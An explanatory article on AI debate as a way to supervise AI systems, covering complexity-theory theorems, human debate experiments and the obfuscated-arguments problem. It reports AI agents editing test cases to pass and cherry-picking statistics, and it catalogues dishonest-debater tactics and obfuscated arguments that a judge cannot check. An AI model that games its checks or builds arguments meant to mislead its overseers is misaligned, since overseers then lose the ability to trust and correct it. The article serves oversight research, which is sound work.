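# Debate as a way to supervise AI: what complexity theory has proved and what remains open

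## What a theorem about debate says

AI debate is a proposed way to train and supervise AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge who is weaker than either of them, and the system that the judge picks as the winner gets the training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. They also proposed analyzing it by replacing the human judge with a simple algorithm and using computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to work out which questions debate can settle. This approach has led to a small body of theorems, whose value depends heavily on their assumptions.

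### The supervision problem

Developers train language models partly through human feedback. A person rates an output, and training pushes the model toward outputs that earn higher ratings. This works as long as the rater can tell good work from bad. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives contract drafting as a case where it breaks down. Misplaced commas in legal texts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so rewarding a model for a correct contract would require an expert to read the whole document for each training example.

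A rater may read an AI's work in full and still miss the problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent doing a quantitative social science project. The agent could compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then build its paper around the most surprising one, and the finished text might not look wrong anywhere. A rater who rewards that paper trains the model to do the same again. Li and colleagues point to software engineering, where AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often find ways to cheat, such as editing the test cases so that they always pass. Scalable oversight is the search for training methods that avoid this problem.

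### The debate game

In the original game, two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and one debater's gain is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge comparing the two will lean toward Bali. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate now depends on how long the passport service takes, which the judge can look up without comparing every destination on earth.

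The debate stops when one debater no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. It continues even if the judge feels sure, because the next statement may change the judge's mind. After Bob's first move, the judge may have forgotten about the passport and thought Bali was obviously right, then settled on Alaska one statement later. Debaters also may not switch to a new answer. If Alice had replied to Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", she would have lost, because Bali was a sufficient counterargument to Alaska.

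These rules make sense for trained players at their best, though they look odd as a model of human discussion, where people are supposed to learn from each other. The full case for an answer is a tree of every relevant point, every counterpoint, every reply and so on, and it is far too large to show to anybody. A debate follows a single path down the tree. If both players are strong and want to win, the path they pick is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn from one game between two Go professionals who is probably the better player, even if the amateur could not evaluate a single move.

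All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They regard whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. A theorem can show only that the claim holds in the mathematical setting it describes.

### Polynomial time, P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with their length n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It takes exponential time if the number grows like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n² is ten thousand, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, and a machine that performs a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish 2ⁿ steps. Theorists therefore use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible", although n¹⁰ is also a polynomial and can be too many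 steps in practice.

Three classes of yes-or-no questions matter for debate:

- **P** contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the questions where a "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof may be to find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* uses a jigsaw puzzle to explain the difference: assembling a large one can take a painstaking search, but a glance at the result shows whether the pieces fit.
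- **PSPACE** contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. An algorithm can wipe its memory and use it again, so this allows a great deal. To count the primes below 2ⁿ, for instance, it can test the numbers one after another and keep only a running total.

Each class contains the one before it. Most theorists believe that they all differ, but nobody has proved even that P differs from NP.

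Irving and colleagues match these classes to ways of supervising an AI system. Let H be a polynomial-time algorithm that plays the judge. If H answers the question q unaided, it can handle the questions in P. If a single AI system supplies a solution x and H only checks it, the reach extends to NP, because the condition for "yes" becomes

∃x H(q, x) = 1,

or in words, "there is an x that H accepts". Add an opponent who may object with a statement y, and the condition becomes

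∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1:

there is a statement by Alice such that, whatever Bob replies, H rules for Alice. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and with a polynomial number of turns the game covers all of PSPACE. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, and they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The point is that the weakness of the judge need not be what limits the method.

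### The judge as an oracle

Human judgment, unlike an algorithm, has no code that anyone can read, so the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues models it as an oracle. In complexity theory, an oracle answers a question in a single step, and no party can inspect how it does so. Here the oracle takes a small question and returns the yes or no that a person would give. The rest of a task is ordinary computation that may consult the oracle.

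The paper's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to search the literature, discard any study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. The analysis is ordinary computation, but deciding whether a study has a "clear" flaw takes judgment, so each such decision is a query to the oracle. Without debate, a person checking the review would have to answer every one of these queries.

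Debaters in this model may also query the oracle, but only the judge's queries count as human work. A debater's query represents the AI system's own prediction, learned in training, of what a person would say.

The model also defines a correct answer as the one people would reach if they could answer every query the task involves. This follows from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, which defines effective supervision as supervision that creates the same incentives as unlimited access to human judgment would. If people would get some queries wrong, those errors become part of what the theorems count as correct, which is one of several reasons researchers dispute the model.

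### What it means for honesty to win

A useful debate protocol needs two guarantees, called completeness and soundness after the terms in the theory of proof systems. Completeness means that a debater who defends a correct answer can win. If Alice has done the caffeine review properly, no objection from Bob should make her lose the debate. Soundness means that an opponent can beat a debater who defends a wrong answer. If Alice threw out a good study to get the result she wanted, Bob should be able to win, for example by pointing to that study.

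When chance is involved, each guarantee is a probability. In the definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge rules for Alice with probability at least c when she is right (completeness) and at most s when she is wrong (soundness), where c is above one half and s is below it. One of their protocols achieves c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, and running the debate many times and taking the majority verdict makes the chance of error as low as one likes. A protocol without completeness is less useful because it rejects good answers, while one without soundness rewards false answers.

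It also matters in what order the players choose their strategies, and here debate theory borrows two ideas from game theory.

A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the opponent does. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the dominant strategy is to bid exactly what the object is worth to you.

A Stackelberg equilibrium describes play in a game where one player commits first and the other responds. For example, a café posts its prices for the season, and its rival reads them before setting its own. The first café does best by choosing its prices with the rival's response in mind.

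For soundness, honesty is dominant if a single strategy for Bob beats every dishonest Alice. A Stackelberg guarantee with Alice as leader requires only that, for every dishonest Alice, some Bob beats her, and a different Alice may call for a different Bob. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) prove only the Stackelberg version because they construct Bob's strategy by playing Alice repeatedly against herself, which requires a fixed Alice to start from. Li and colleagues, whose own protocol makes honesty dominant, call the Stackelberg condition "technically much weaker" and add that training toward dominant strategies is more stable in practice. The claim about stability is plausible, but they report no experiment that tests it.

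A guarantee can also hold for each question or only on average over many. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains in its May 2025 research agenda why an average may not be enough. Learning theory usually treats the small share of errors that remain as randomly scattered, but a sufficiently advanced system might be able to choose where its errors fall.

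### The five parts of a debate theorem

A theorem about debate must specify five things: how much computing power the debaters have, how to model the judge, which class of questions the theorem covers, in what sense honesty wins, and what resources the debate requires of each party. The table compares three of the main results on these points. T is the number of steps needed to answer the question when every human judgment is available. The entries for prover-estimator debate follow the July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the main theorem.

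| | Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 (version with a deterministic oracle) | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Debaters' power** | Unlimited | Honest debater: polynomial time. Dishonest debater: unlimited | Limited; Bob may use somewhat more than Alice |
| **Judge** | Polynomial-time algorithm | Algorithm that can query the human-judgment oracle | Algorithm that can query the human-judgment oracle |
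| **Questions** | All of PSPACE | Those with a full, polynomial-length solution whose every step a person could judge | Those that Alice can split into subclaims she can answer, where small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion |
| **How honesty wins** | Optimal play gives the correct answer | With certainty, against any opponent | Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader; correct on all but a small share of questions |
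| **Cost** | Polynomially many statements and polynomial time for the judge; no bound for the debaters | About T log T steps for the honest debater; a constant number of human judgments | Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split; one human judgment at the end |

The results are hard to rank because each is stronger in one row of the table and weaker in another. The 2018 theorem covers by far the most questions, but an honest debater may need exponential time to play well. The 2023 theorem makes honest play computationally feasible, but Alice must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. Prover-estimator debate spares her most of that writing, but it excludes correct arguments that depend on a few delicate subclaims, and its guarantee of honesty is weaker. The protocol of Li and colleagues handles the same class of problems and improves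 the fourth row, because honesty becomes a dominant strategy and the guarantee holds for each question separately.

"Debate can solve PSPACE" is a theorem only under the conditions listed in the rest of the first column. For example, the known proof fails if the debaters have only realistic computing power. People often overlook these conditions, and stating the theorem in this form helps prevent that.

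### Two ways for a question to be open

Some open questions about debate are precisely stated and lack only a proof. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work as the number of bits the judge has to read, from the question and the debate together. One open question is whether there is a problem in P, with questions n bits long, for which every debate requires the judge to read at least log₂ n + 6 bits. Every term in this question is defined, so the answer is yes or no and doesn't depend on what anyone believes about human judges. It may still be very hard to find. A yes would imply that the problem needs logic circuits with at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n.

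Other questions contain a term without an agreed definition, most often one that describes the judge. In its agenda, UK AISI asks for debate protocols that withstand "systematic human error" and concedes that many of the listed problems are not yet concrete enough to work on. A commenter on the agenda asked what error would not be systematic, given a detailed enough model of people. In reply, the team proposed to assume that people are wrong on some unknown small fraction of queries, measured against some distribution, and to look for protocols that detect when errors of that size could change the result. This gives mathematicians something to prove or refute, though the team acknowledged that it is still a big assumption about humans.

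## Theorems for debaters with unlimited computing power

If the debaters can compute anything and the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, debates with a polynomial number of bits can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. A debate settles a question if Alice, who argues for "yes", can force a win whenever the true answer is "yes", and Bob can force a win whenever it is "no".

### Games of "there is" and "for all"

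A judge working alone can answer the questions in P, and with one message from Alice, the judge can also answer those in NP. If Bob can reply, the judge can answer further questions, such as whether a given logical formula has a shorter equivalent. Alice writes down a shorter formula, Bob gives an input on which the two formulas differ, if one exists, and the judge evaluates both on that input. Without Bob, the judge might have to try every input, and a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

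Each further message that the rules allow adds a level to what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. Debate reaches PSPACE once the number of messages may grow with the length of the question. Quantified Boolean formulas show how. These are logical formulas in which a "there is" or a "for all" introduces each variable, for example:

there is x₁, for all x₂, there is x₃: (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃).

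To debate whether the formula is true, the players go through the variables from left to right. Alice picks the value of each "there is" variable and Bob the value of each "for all" variable. The judge then plugs in the values, and Alice wins if both brackets are true.

Alice should start by setting x₁ to true, which makes the first bracket true whatever Bob does. If Bob sets x₂ to true, she sets x₃ to true and wins. If he sets x₂ to false, the second bracket is already true and she wins with any x₃. The formula is therefore true. If she had started by setting x₁ to false, Bob could have made the first bracket false by setting x₂ to false.

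With a third bracket, (x₂ or not x₃), the last two brackets are both true only when x₃ equals x₂. Alice still wins, because she sees x₂ before she picks x₃. If the formula listed x₃ before x₂, Bob would pick the opposite value and win. In a long formula, a written plan could not replace Alice's ability to react to Bob's moves. If Bob has 50 variables, a complete plan may need a different reply to each of 2⁵⁰ sequences of his moves, while the debate uses only one of those sequences.

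Deciding whether such a formula is true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any other PSPACE question into one. Irving and colleagues prove their theorem by citing this textbook fact, but a direct proof shows more of how debate works.

### Why the class is exactly PSPACE

One half of the proof shows that debate can settle only problems in PSPACE. A machine with a polynomial amount of memory can determine who wins a debate under optimal play by searching all possible debates. It plays out one complete debate, runs the judge on it, notes the winner, then backs up one move and tries the alternative. At any moment it needs to store only the current debate and a note on each of its moves. The search may take exponential time, which PSPACE allows.

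The other half shows that every PSPACE question has a debate. Suppose a machine answers the question, and a full snapshot of it takes S bits. There are at most 2^S different snapshots, and a machine that returns to an earlier one loops forever. So if the machine ever answers "yes", it does so within 2^S steps.

Alice claims that the machine gets from its starting snapshot to a "yes" snapshot in at most 2^S steps. Nobody could show the judge all of these steps, so the debate cuts the claim in half again and again:

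1. Alice states the snapshot at the midpoint. This turns her claim into two claims, each about half as many steps.
2. Bob picks the half that he says is false, and that half becomes the new claim.
3. After S rounds the claim covers a single step, which the judge checks.

If Alice's claim is true, she can give the real midpoint, so both halves are true and Bob has no false half to pick. If her claim is false, no midpoint makes both halves true, so Bob can always keep the debate on a false claim until the judge sees it. k rounds are enough to check 2^k steps, so 30 rounds are enough for a computation of about a billion steps.

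Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting primes. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must now state a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one and she has to split again. The debate could go like this:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
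|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks that her counts add up at each split and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. For the primes below 2ⁿ, the debate takes n rounds.

### Alternation and competing provers

This theorem is decades older than AI debate. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved both halves of it in *Alternation* (1981), adapting the midpoint trick from an earlier result by Savitch. Instead of two debaters, they described an alternating machine. At some steps, which correspond to Alice's moves, the machine accepts if at least one of its possible next moves leads to acceptance. At the other steps, which correspond to Bob's moves, it accepts only if all of them do.

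They also proved that an ordinary machine with polynomial memory can do everything an alternating machine does in polynomial time, and that an alternating machine with polynomial memory can do everything an ordinary machine does in exponential time. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* traces debates with a fixed number of turns back even further, to work by Stockmeyer and by Wrathall in 1976.

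Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced a related model in which two provers compete to convince a judge who questions each of them in private. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit Feige and Kilian's 1997 paper with the main result, that one round of private questions and answers covers exactly PSPACE and polynomially many rounds cover EXP, the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.

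The search argument above fails when messages are secret. A prover who cannot see the opponent's messages has to make the same move in every position that looks the same to it, so a machine can no longer find the best play one position at a time. Work on AI debate has mostly moved toward less secrecy. Irving and colleagues even suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal computations, which would make deliberate lies easier to discover.

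### What is only an analogy

Irving and colleagues draw an analogy between complexity classes and ways of training AI systems, in which P corresponds to supervised learning, NP to reinforcement learning, and higher classes to training through games. These pairings are unproven. Irving and colleagues also point out that the model's judges have limited computing power but never make mistakes.

The theorem may also not carry over to people when debates are long. In a debate of 100 statements, a person might be able to follow only three at a time. The theorem still holds under this restriction, because a judge who checks short stretches separately can decide every problem in PSPACE. But Irving and colleagues expect that people who judge this way may be weaker or make more errors.

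The midpoint trick can also fail when the computation involves chance. Suppose the question is how a storm will develop, and each step of the simulation includes random noise. A dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely. Bob then has no false half to pick. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially in a chaotic environment. They left open whether a more natural protocol exists.

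### Cross-examination

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read the whole debate, which could be far too long for a person. The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on the judge's time therefore defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits, over all possible debate protocols, that the judge has to read from the question and the debate in the worst case. The debate can be any length.

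The main tool is cross-examination, which comes from earlier work on debate. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate and the gate's two inputs, and checks whether the gate would produce that value from those inputs.

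If Alice is honest, every gate is right and Bob can point to nothing. If her final answer is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, because a circuit whose gates all work correctly on the true input produces the true output. To name one of s gates, Bob needs about log₂ s bits, so the judge reads at most

log₂ s + 3

bits in total, rounding the logarithm up.

For a small example, take the eight bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and ask whether the number of ones is odd. There are four ones, so the answer is no. A circuit can find this with seven gates that each output 1 if their two inputs differ:

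- Gates 1 to 4 compare neighboring pairs of bits and give 1, 0, 0, 1.
- Gate 5 combines gates 1 and 2 and gives 1.
- Gate 6 combines gates 3 and 4 and gives 1.
- Gate 7 combines gates 5 and 6 and gives 0, the answer.

Alice wants the answer to be 1, so she writes 0 for gate 6, which makes gate 7 come out as 1. Bob uses three bits to name gate 6. The judge then reads Alice's values for gates 3, 4 and 6, which are 0, 1 and 0. Because 0 and 1 differ, gate 6 should have been 1, so the judge rules for Bob. The judge has read six bits in total. With a million input bits, the circuit has 999,999 gates and the judge reads 23 bits.

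Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyze a protocol in which the debaters take turns picking the next gate on a path from the circuit's output to a single input bit. This keeps the debate short, but the judge reads about as many bits as the circuit has layers. For a circuit with n² gates in n layers, the judge reads about n bits, compared with about 2 log₂ n + 3 in cross-examination. However, cross-examination requires Alice to write out all n² gates.

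### PSPACE with a logarithmic number of bits

Cross-examination can also be applied to the judge's computation. Alice and Bob first finish any debate for a PSPACE question as usual. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the computation the judge would have done after reading the whole debate, and Bob may challenge one gate. If the judge's circuit has m gates, the new judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits. The original judge ran in polynomial time, so m is polynomial in n and log₂ m is at most a constant times log₂ n, written O(log n). Repeating this on the new judge gains nothing, because each use adds three more bits.

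The converse is also true. A judge who reads at most a log₂ n bits, for some constant a, follows a plan: read this bit, and depending on the answer read that one. The plan mentions fewer than nᵃ positions altogether, so the players can leave out any round of the debate that it never touches. A debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-size plan remains, and such a debate can settle only questions in PSPACE, given the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore get an exact match:

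PSPACE/poly = the functions with debate query complexity O(log n).

The "/poly" means the machine may use a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the question. It appears because the definition allows a different plan for every n and does not require a way to find these plans.

Applying this to human judges needs a further step, because the debaters must know the judge's circuit, and a person has no gates for Bob to point to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges and judges who consult human values among their open problems.

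### Why the judge cannot read less

A judge who reads at most ℓ bits has a plan with fewer than 2^ℓ positions. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, each must appear somewhere in the plan, because a bit that the judge never reads under any circumstances cannot affect who wins. So 2^ℓ must be larger than n, and ℓ larger than log₂ n. For a million bits, the judge needs at least 20, since 2¹⁹ is only 524,288.

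Flipping coins barely lowers this limit. Suppose again that the answer depends on every bit. Then for each position i there are two questions that differ only in bit i, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". Let Alice play as she honestly would on the "yes" question and Bob as he honestly would on the "no" question. The resulting debate could occur on either question, because one debater is honest in each case. The judge can tell which question it is only by reading bit i.

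If a judge reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits, the plan contains fewer than n/8 positions. For at least seven eighths of the pairs, the judge gives the same verdict on both questions and gets one of them wrong. The error rate over all the pairs is therefore at least 7/16, more than the one third that Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow. A judge who flips coins picks one such plan at random, so the average error rate is also at least 7/16. For a million bits, coins can reduce the minimum number of bits the judge must read from 20 to 17 at best.

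This result is compatible with a much older one that seems to contradict it. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proved that a judge who flips O(log n) coins can settle any PSPACE question by reading a constant number of bits of the debate, however long it is. But the 1995 paper counts only bits of the debate and lets the judge read the question without counting those bits. If the question is a large body of code that a person is supposed to oversee, the 2026 measure is closer to how much a judge would actually have to read.

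### Do a million bits need only 20 queries?

The method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses log₂ m + 3 queries, where m is the size of the circuit that the debaters cross-examine, and m can grow much faster than the length of the input. They conclude that a million-bit input requires "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity of the problem", but log₂ of a million, or about 20, is the minimum for any answer that depends on every bit.

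According to Drucker, the size of the judge's circuit grows in proportion to n for quantified Boolean formulas, and roughly like S² for a question that a machine can answer with S bits of memory. The table uses these sizes for n = 1,000,000, assuming ten gates per input bit for the formulas. Its last two rows ignore constant and logarithmic factors, which would add some bits.

| Question | Size of the circuit | Bits the judge reads |
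|---|---|---|
| Is the number of ones odd? | 10⁶ | 23 |
| Is a quantified Boolean formula true? | 10⁷ | 27 |
| A question that needs n bits of memory | 10¹² | 43 |
| A question that needs n² bits of memory | 10²⁴ | 83 |

A better protocol might improve some of these numbers, but a counting argument shows that 20 bits cannot be enough for every function in the class. There are 2 to the power 2⁶⁰ functions of a million bits that depend only on the first 60, since each is a table of 2⁶⁰ answers. If a judge reads at most 50 bits, the judge's plan can be written down in fewer than 2⁵⁶ bits, once the players leave out the rounds that the plan never uses. Each plan works for at most one function, and there are far fewer plans than functions, so most of these functions need a judge who reads more than 50 bits.

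Since 60 is about 3 log₂ n, a table has roughly n³ entries and fits into the hint, so these functions are in PSPACE/poly. The same argument with longer tables shows that no single constant in O(log n) works for the whole class.

The practical point still holds, since even 83 bits is about ten typed characters. But the count does not include the time a person would need to understand the one disputed step.

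### The link to circuit lower bounds

The counting argument shows that functions with high debate query complexity exist, but it doesn't identify a specific one. Doing so is much harder, because cross-examination turns any small circuit into a debate that needs few queries. Proving that a function has high debate query complexity therefore also proves that it has no small circuit.

Suppose someone proved that an explicit function f, one that belongs to P or NP, requires the judge to read at least log₂ n + 6 bits. If s is the size of the smallest circuit for f, then

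log₂ n + 6 ≤ log₂ s + 3.

Subtracting 3 from both sides gives log₂ s ≥ log₂ n + 3, so s is at least 8n. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit function is about 5n, which Iwama and Morizumi proved in 2002. A function with a circuit of size 5n has debate query complexity of at most about log₂ n + 5.3, so no one can currently prove a lower bound of log₂ n + 6 for an explicit function.

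Brown-Cohen and colleagues see two possible explanations. One is that every function in P has a debate in which the judge reads only a few bits more than the minimum. The other is that some function in P does not, in which case debate offers a new way to attack circuit lower bounds by counting only what the judge reads. A function whose debates all require the judge to read many bits must need a large circuit, but the converse does not hold, because the judge's circuit may be small even when the function's own circuit is large.

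### The cost to the honest debater

These theorems limit the judge's work but not the debaters'. This matters little for questions in P. In cross-examination, an honest Alice only has to run the circuit, and Bob only has to run it too and compare. Beyond P, an honest debater may need an enormous amount of computation. For example, to give the state at the midpoint of a computation with 2^k steps, Alice may have to carry out half of them.

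In the prime-counting debate, an honest Alice must know the number of primes below 2ⁿ. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 200 that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could finish. The judge does about 200 additions and tests one number for primality.

Bob faces the same problem when Alice lies. To choose the false half, he needs the true count for at least one half, and the theorem assumes that he has it. With realistic computing power, he may be sure that her total is wrong but unable to find the error. Researchers call this problem an obfuscated argument.

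## The obfuscated arguments problem

An obfuscated argument is a wrong argument with so many plausible steps that neither debater can efficiently find the false one, even when both know the conclusion is false. Irving and others had already pointed out that debate might fail if playing well takes too much computation. The problem became more pressing in 2019 and 2020, when researchers and contractors at OpenAI debated physics questions with each other and the dishonest side could often build such an argument.

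### Debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first stage of this work in *Writeup*. Their two debaters stood in for highly capable AI systems. One honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful conceptual thinking but little mathematics. One example is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, in at most ten minutes. A small statistical edge would not have been enough, because in theory honesty should have a systematic advantage.

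Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team therefore changed the rules each time it found a dishonest tactic that worked. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published in December 2020, list the tactics and the changes, which include these:

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Ignored questions and steered away from weak points | Each debater lists claims, the other objects, and the next round covers a single disputed claim |
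| Made true claims that together suggested something false | Debaters may also dispute which answer the claims support |
| Used a vague phrase and later chose whichever meaning was convenient | The opponent may question a copy of the debater, saved at the moment of the statement |
| Reopened the same question again and again | Choosing the next claim costs a small part of the score |
| Claimed 99.99% confidence where 98% was right | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for wins |

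Vague phrases were a particular problem. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over." The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice without the air, and in that case the water need not spill over. Questioning a saved copy forces the debater to settle on one meaning before knowing which part of the argument the opponent will attack. The team called this cross-examination, but it differs from the protocol of the same name in which Bob points to one wrong gate. For debaters with unlimited computing power, questioning a saved copy extends the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the questions where a "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

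None of these rules helps an honest debater who cannot find the error. Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction both jets had to reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and should squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this was wrong, but she could not say which step failed.

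A judge might still have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing. But the judge would have been weighing two whole arguments against each other, and debate is meant to let the judge decide on one small claim.

### Testing for primes and finding factors

The clearest example comes from number theory, where a computer can tell that a number is composite without finding any of its factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't show what its factors are. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of this idea, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

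Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, which is about 9.5 here, so Alice has to defend the claim that no number from 2 to 9 divides 91. She splits this claim in half, Bob picks a half, and she splits again:

| Alice's claim | Her two subclaims | The false one |
|---|---|---|
| No factor from 2 to 9 | None from 2 to 5; none from 6 to 9 | None from 6 to 9 |
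| No factor from 6 to 9 | None from 6 to 7; none from 8 to 9 | None from 6 to 7 |
| No factor from 6 to 7 | 6 is not a factor; 7 is not a factor | 7 is not a factor |

If Bob picks the false half each time, the judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and rules for Bob. If he picks a true half even once, Alice has only true claims left to defend, and she wins. Because 91 is small, Bob can try all eight candidates before the debate starts, so he always wins.

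Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The primality test needs about 2,000 multiplications, so both debaters can quickly learn that the number is composite. But there are now about 10³⁰⁸ candidate factors. The debate still lasts only about a thousand rounds, and Alice's part is easy even though she can't find a factor, since she only names a midpoint and denies that there is a factor on either side of it. Bob can't find one either, but he would have to know where a factor is to pick the false half every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for factoring, and that the security of RSA encryption relies on factoring being hard.

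Bob could instead present the primality test together with a proof that it works. Alice can then reply as he did to her, that some step of the proof must be wrong but she doesn't know which. If the judge checks a random step from each argument, Bob's will be correct, and Alice's almost always will be too.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat debate in practice. Bob might persuade the judge that errors in his proof would be much easier to find than factors of N, so that Alice's failure to find an error counts against her. They worry more about subjects in which honest and dishonest arguments look alike.

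### The odds of a blind choice

If Alice splits each claim into q subclaims and the debate goes through d splits, there are q^d final claims. Suppose that exactly one of them is false and that Bob has no idea where it is. He picks the right subclaim with probability 1/q at each split, so he reaches the false claim with probability

1/q × 1/q × … × 1/q = 1/q^d.

For q = 10 and d = 6, this is one in a million. Bob would need about 690,000 independent debates to have an even chance of finding the error at least once. In training, Alice would be rewarded for a wrong answer almost every time.

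Even if 1,000 of the million final claims are false, Bob has only a one in a thousand chance of picking a false one if he still chooses blindly. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws.

The debate about counting primes has a similar weakness. Suppose the debaters can count exactly only in short intervals and have to estimate in longer ones, a case that Barnes and colleagues analyze for counting in general. Alice claims 16 primes too many and assigns half of the surplus to each half of the range. Bob cannot estimate precisely enough to know which of her counts is worse. If the surplus ends up as 16 separate errors spread over 1,024 short intervals, Bob has a 1/64 chance of finding one by choosing at random.

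These numbers depend on Bob having no information about where the error is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, likewise describes an opponent who "can do no better than random guessing." But if Bob had a vague sense of where the error was and picked the right one of ten subclaims half the time, his chance of finding it over six splits would rise from one in a million to one in 64. The chance in a debate between AI systems could fall between these two or outside them, depending on what the debaters know.

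### The version with two oracles

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, by Brown-Cohen and Irving, describes the problem without reference to primes. In addition to the oracle for human judgment, it gives the debaters a second oracle, which represents the heuristics an AI system has learned. Both oracles can now return "don't know" as well as yes or no. The debaters' oracle can answer every question the human oracle can, and some it can't. A person could check any answer from the debaters' oracle, but only by working through many smaller steps.

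For example, suppose a task takes 1,000 steps with the debaters' oracle, and each of those steps expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge. The full human-judgeable argument is then a million steps long. In a recursive debate, Alice writes only the 1,000 oracle steps. Bob points to one, Alice expands it into 1,000 smaller steps, and Bob points to one of those for the judge to check. Alice writes 2,000 steps in total.

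This works as long as the debaters' oracle can answer the questions. If it returns "don't know" for each of the first 1,000 steps, Alice can still confidently state an answer for each one. One of these answers may be false, and Bob, who has the same oracle, can't tell which. To be sure of finding it, he has to expand all 1,000 steps, which brings the total back to a million.

Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob expose Alice's bluff. In the factoring case, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some interval. If she confidently says it doesn't, he can show her the factor. This works only if Bob can create questions whose answers only he knows, and if Alice can't tell them from the real ones.

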